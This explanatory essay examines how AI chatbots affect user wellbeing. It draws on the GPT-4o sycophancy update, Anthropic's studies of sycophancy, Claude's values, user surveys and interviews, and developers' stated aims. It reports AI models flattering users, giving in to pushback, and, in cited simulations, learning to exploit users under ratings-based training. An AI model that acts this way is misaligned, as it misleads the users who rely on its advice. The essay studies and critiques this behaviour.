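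The ChatGPT update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour more agreeable replies and probably amplified the problem. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory generally increased it.

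Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The GPT-4o episode resembles the simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which chatbots trained on ratings learned to exploit some users, but it involved real customers. It is limited evidence about the effect of thumbs-up data, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a version of the update without the ratings. The randomized experiment with heart emojis by Han and colleagues is stronger evidence on that point. The GPT-4o episode does show that a large company, using its ordinary checks, took users' approval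 as a reason to release a model that it soon considered bad for them.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and some wrote about the change as the loss of a friend. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. In January 2026, it announced in *Retiring GPT-4o* that it would remove the model from ChatGPT permanently. It said that these paying customers had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, but most users did not pay and so could not choose it.

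The version they missed was not the April update, which had lasted only a few days. Their protests are strong evidence that they wanted the model back, but don't show whether it was good for them. A lonely user who slept and ate better while talking with GPT-4o every evening had a good reason to object, and so, in a different sense, did someone who had stopped seeing friends because of it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that was over a million people. The company based this estimate on users' messages, which don't show how the rest of their lives were going.

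### Advice that supports, reframes or resists

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. Removing repeat users left about 639,000, of which around 6 percent were requests for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or how to deal with a partner. A Claude model then judged whether the assistant had been sycophantic, for example by giving in too easily or praising without cause.

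It found sycophancy in 9 percent of the guidance conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. People who wanted relationship advice also disputed Claude's answers more often than average (21 percent against 15 percent). Sycophancy occurred in 18 percent of conversations where the user pushed back and 9 percent of those where the user did not. Claude gets only one side of a quarrel, so a persistent user can keep adding one-sided detail until agreement seems reasonable.

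Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations for training. For each one, the model produced two replies, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's written principles. The researchers then tested newer models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they seem to have said already. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it improved on other subjects too.

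Each new model differs from the last in many ways, so Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement. The grader was also a Claude model, so it may share some blind spots with the models it graded. The study measured Claude's replies, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead of Claude. The better evidence that less flattery is good for users comes from the randomized trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, where it had a small effect on people's satisfaction with their social lives.

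*Values in the Wild* (2025), by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, examined how Claude responds to the values users express. From about 700,000 conversations in February 2025, the researchers selected about 308,000 in which the answer called for judgment and had a Claude model label the values that appeared. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2 percent of these conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0 percent. In 6.6 percent it reframed them, acknowledging the user's values while adding another perspective. In most of the others its response was milder or neutral, or the user expressed no clear values.

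Claude reframed most often when people asked for advice about their feelings or relationships, and resisted most often when they wanted something it considered unethical. If a user says she has stopped answering her sister's calls because she values her independence, a reframing reply might take that value seriously and ask whether the calls really threaten it. This could lead her to reconsider what she wants for a reason she can explain. The study recorded how Claude responded but not what users wanted afterwards.

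Claude also tended to repeat people's values back to them. If someone mentioned authenticity, Claude was likely to mention it too. The labels do not show whether it did this because it understood the user or because it was trying to please them. Users probably like the repetition either way. Since 2026, a few outside researchers have been able to study such questions themselves. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* describes three institutions designing and running their own studies on Claude's usage data. According to a news story carried by Webull, their early findings are that warmer replies tended to come with more positive reactions from users, and refusals or disagreement with more objections. Users' reactions to a reframing reply are therefore a doubtful guide to its value, since even good advice may annoy them if it begins by disagreeing.

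### Asking users how their lives are going

Transcripts leave out most of what matters for wellbeing, so Anthropic has also asked users directly. Its *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026) reports on about 2,000 Claude users whose answers the researchers linked to their records. The main finding is that users' wellbeing tended to be more closely related to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

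Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*). Respondents rated their satisfaction with life, how capable they felt, how well they knew themselves, and their relationships. Just under 70 percent said life was going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public.

Among users of the ordinary Claude app, the number of minutes, active days and conversations had almost no relationship to any of the four ratings, even for the heaviest users. Among users of Claude Code, a tool for programmers, heavier use was associated with slightly higher life satisfaction and a slightly stronger sense of capability.

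Intentional use, meaning use on purpose and not out of habit, was related to all four. The table gives the correlations and their squares.

| Rating | Correlation with intentional use | Share of differences accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | 13% |
| Relationships | 0.29 | 8% |
| Capability | 0.21 | 4% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 3% |

Self-knowledge, the rating closest to what values clarification is supposed to provide, has the highest correlation. But people who know what they want tend to open an app for a reason. They may also describe themselves as deliberate in one answer and self-aware in the next because both answers express the same opinion of themselves. Among participants, 86 percent said that they chose deliberately to use AI and 76 percent felt able to control how much they used it, although 38 percent admitted that they sometimes turned to it out of habit.

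Anthropic acknowledges that, without random assignment, the survey can't show whether deliberate use improves people's lives, whether people with good lives find it easier to be deliberate, or whether something else, such as a secure job, causes both. The late-night user would score low on control, and her relationships may well have suffered, but she might have turned to the chatbot because her friends had already moved away.

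The lack of a relationship with minutes of use is just as hard to interpret. Suppose an hour with Claude every evening costs one person sleep and makes her less satisfied, while another uses the hour to finish work and has dinner with his children. If their answers were averaged, the amount of use would appear to make no difference. The same would happen if heavy use made people lonelier but sociable people used Claude more to begin with. Randomized experiments don't have this problem, and the one by Zhao and colleagues, in which people stopped using AI assistants for two weeks, found a small fall in loneliness. So the survey is not good evidence that the amount of use is harmless.

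Following the same people for six months gives slightly better evidence. Life satisfaction hardly changed, but the sense of capability fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24. One in four of these young adults thought one of their skills had declined because of AI, compared with 7 percent of people aged 45 or older. The young adults were also the least deliberate in their use of AI.

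People whose use of Claude had risen did not account for the decline, which counts against growing reliance as the explanation. Many young people start a course or a new job in September, which can make them feel less capable than they did in March. The survey had no comparison group of people who did not use AI, so it cannot separate an effect of AI from an effect of the season. People may also judge themselves by a higher standard after watching an assistant do in a minute what takes them an afternoon, in which case their skills might be unchanged.

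Feeling less capable and being less capable need different tests. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 52 developers in which those who had AI help understood the material less well, except when they used it for explanations. That supports the survey's distinction between ways of using AI, at least for learning to program. But the developers chose whether to ask for explanations, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

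Only 28 percent of the original participants answered the second survey. The reported fall in capability is too small if people who felt worse were more likely to drop out, and too large if they were more eager to complain. The researchers also wrote their own questions. An established scale would have allowed a comparison with the earlier trials, where differences of a tenth of a standard deviation are typical. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher quoted by Faisal, said it would have been fairly easy to use established measures, and doubted that the results apply to people in general. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson noted Anthropic's conflict of interest but said the findings matched what he had seen.

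### From productivity to time with family

Another project, described in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, asked people what they wanted. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk with an AI interviewer during one week in December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did so. The interviewer, a version of Claude, asked a fixed list of questions and follow-up questions based on the answers. Other Claude models then sorted each person's main wish into a single category.

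One question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Many people first asked for help with productivity, but other priorities came out when the interviewer asked what getting their wish would make possible. Someone who had asked for automated emails turned out to want more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said greater efficiency had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A freelancer in Japan wanted to spend less mental effort on clients' problems and have time to read.

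In the final count, 11 percent mainly wanted time for relationships, leisure and rest, and 14 percent wanted AI to help them grow or feel better. The largest group, 19 percent, wanted to do better work. The published totals don't show how many people changed their answer during the interview, or how many switched from family to work.

This could be a simple form of values clarification. When asked what they want, people often name the means because they have been thinking about it, and a follow-up question lets them explain the purpose. If that happened here, the person who asked for automated emails wanted time with family all along, and the interview made the stated preference more accurate without changing the underlying one. An assistant that knew this could suggest which emails didn't need an answer.

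But the question also assumes that productivity is a means to something else. Marketing researchers use a similar technique called laddering. They keep asking customers why a product's features matter to them, and the answers usually move from practical features to broad values like security or family. Few people would say they want their emails automated so that they can write better emails. When they have to name a further purpose, family is an easy answer that nobody will question, just as the students Maio and Olson studied found it easier to prize their values than to argue for them.

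The start of the interview may well also have led participants to look for a value to mention. In a full transcript that one participant published as *anthropic research subject #80,508*, the interviewer says it will ask "what experiences, values, and needs" shape the person's vision of AI. ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, lists some other limitations that Anthropic acknowledges: the participants were active Claude users, the interview asked about hopes before fears, and Anthropic both built the interviewer and conducted the research.

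An experiment could test whether the interviewer's follow-up question clarifies what people want or prompts their answer. The interviewer could ask a random half of the participants what their wish would make possible outside work, and the other half what they would enjoy about the work itself. If both halves talked about family, that would be good evidence that they had wanted time with family all along. If the second half talked about craftsmanship and solving hard problems, much of the answer would have come from the follow-up question. Researchers could also ask everyone again after a month, without any lead-in, and check how those who mentioned family had spent the time they saved, since people may sincerely say they want to be home for dinner and then fill the free hour with more work.

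Some of the interviews describe changes in how people live. An American software engineer said that their mother, who sees AI as a friend, had become more peaceful and had taken up running, painting and dancing with other people. If the engineer is right about the cause, this is close to a shift in preferences toward wellbeing. A South Korean user, however, said that during a difficult time with a friend, they talked more with Claude because it understood them, and lost the friend. They called it "a stupid choice". Both people were looking back at what had happened, which they could not have done in a rating at the end of a conversation. But such stories, which Anthropic selected from a collection of 80,000, are weak evidence of which outcome is more common.

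### What the developers say they are aiming for

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, tells the model to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. It says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a caring friend is, and that reliance on Claude is acceptable when the user would endorse it on reflection. It appeals to users' informed preferences in this way, but it also warns against enforcing them by describing moralizing and paternalism as disrespectful.

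OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) has a more modest aim. The company says it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. If someone asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should help her think it through rather than give her the answer. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, likewise tells them not to be sycophantic. But the company also pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful.

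The two aims would lead to different behaviour with the late-night user. If she comes for conversation and gets it, ChatGPT has done what she came for, and her return the next night counts in its favour. Under the constitution, Claude should also consider whether she would endorse these evenings on reflection, and perhaps ask about them. That seems better for her, but Claude could more easily be wrong about what is good for her. If Claude does the reflecting for her, it also comes close to what Sharma and colleagues warn against, so asking whether she is happy with her evenings would be safer than judging them.

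Neither document is evidence of how much the companies' aims affect people's lives. The rates of sycophancy in relationship conversations come from models that Anthropic had already trained to care about users' wellbeing, and OpenAI did not intend the April update to flatter anyone. Outsiders could judge the effect of these aims only if the companies regularly published measurements of how users fare.

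In July 2026 Anthropic introduced Reflect, a dashboard that lets people look back at how they use Claude. It leaves the judgment to the user, which avoids some of the risk that Claude will decide for her. The late-night user, for example, might notice how many of her conversations took place after eleven. People who choose to look at the dashboard are probably more deliberate than average to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would reveal little about its effects. Anthropic could learn more by showing it to a randomly chosen half of a large group of users. After six months it could ask both halves how their lives were going and whether they used Claude as they would like to, then compare their answers with the times of day they had used it.
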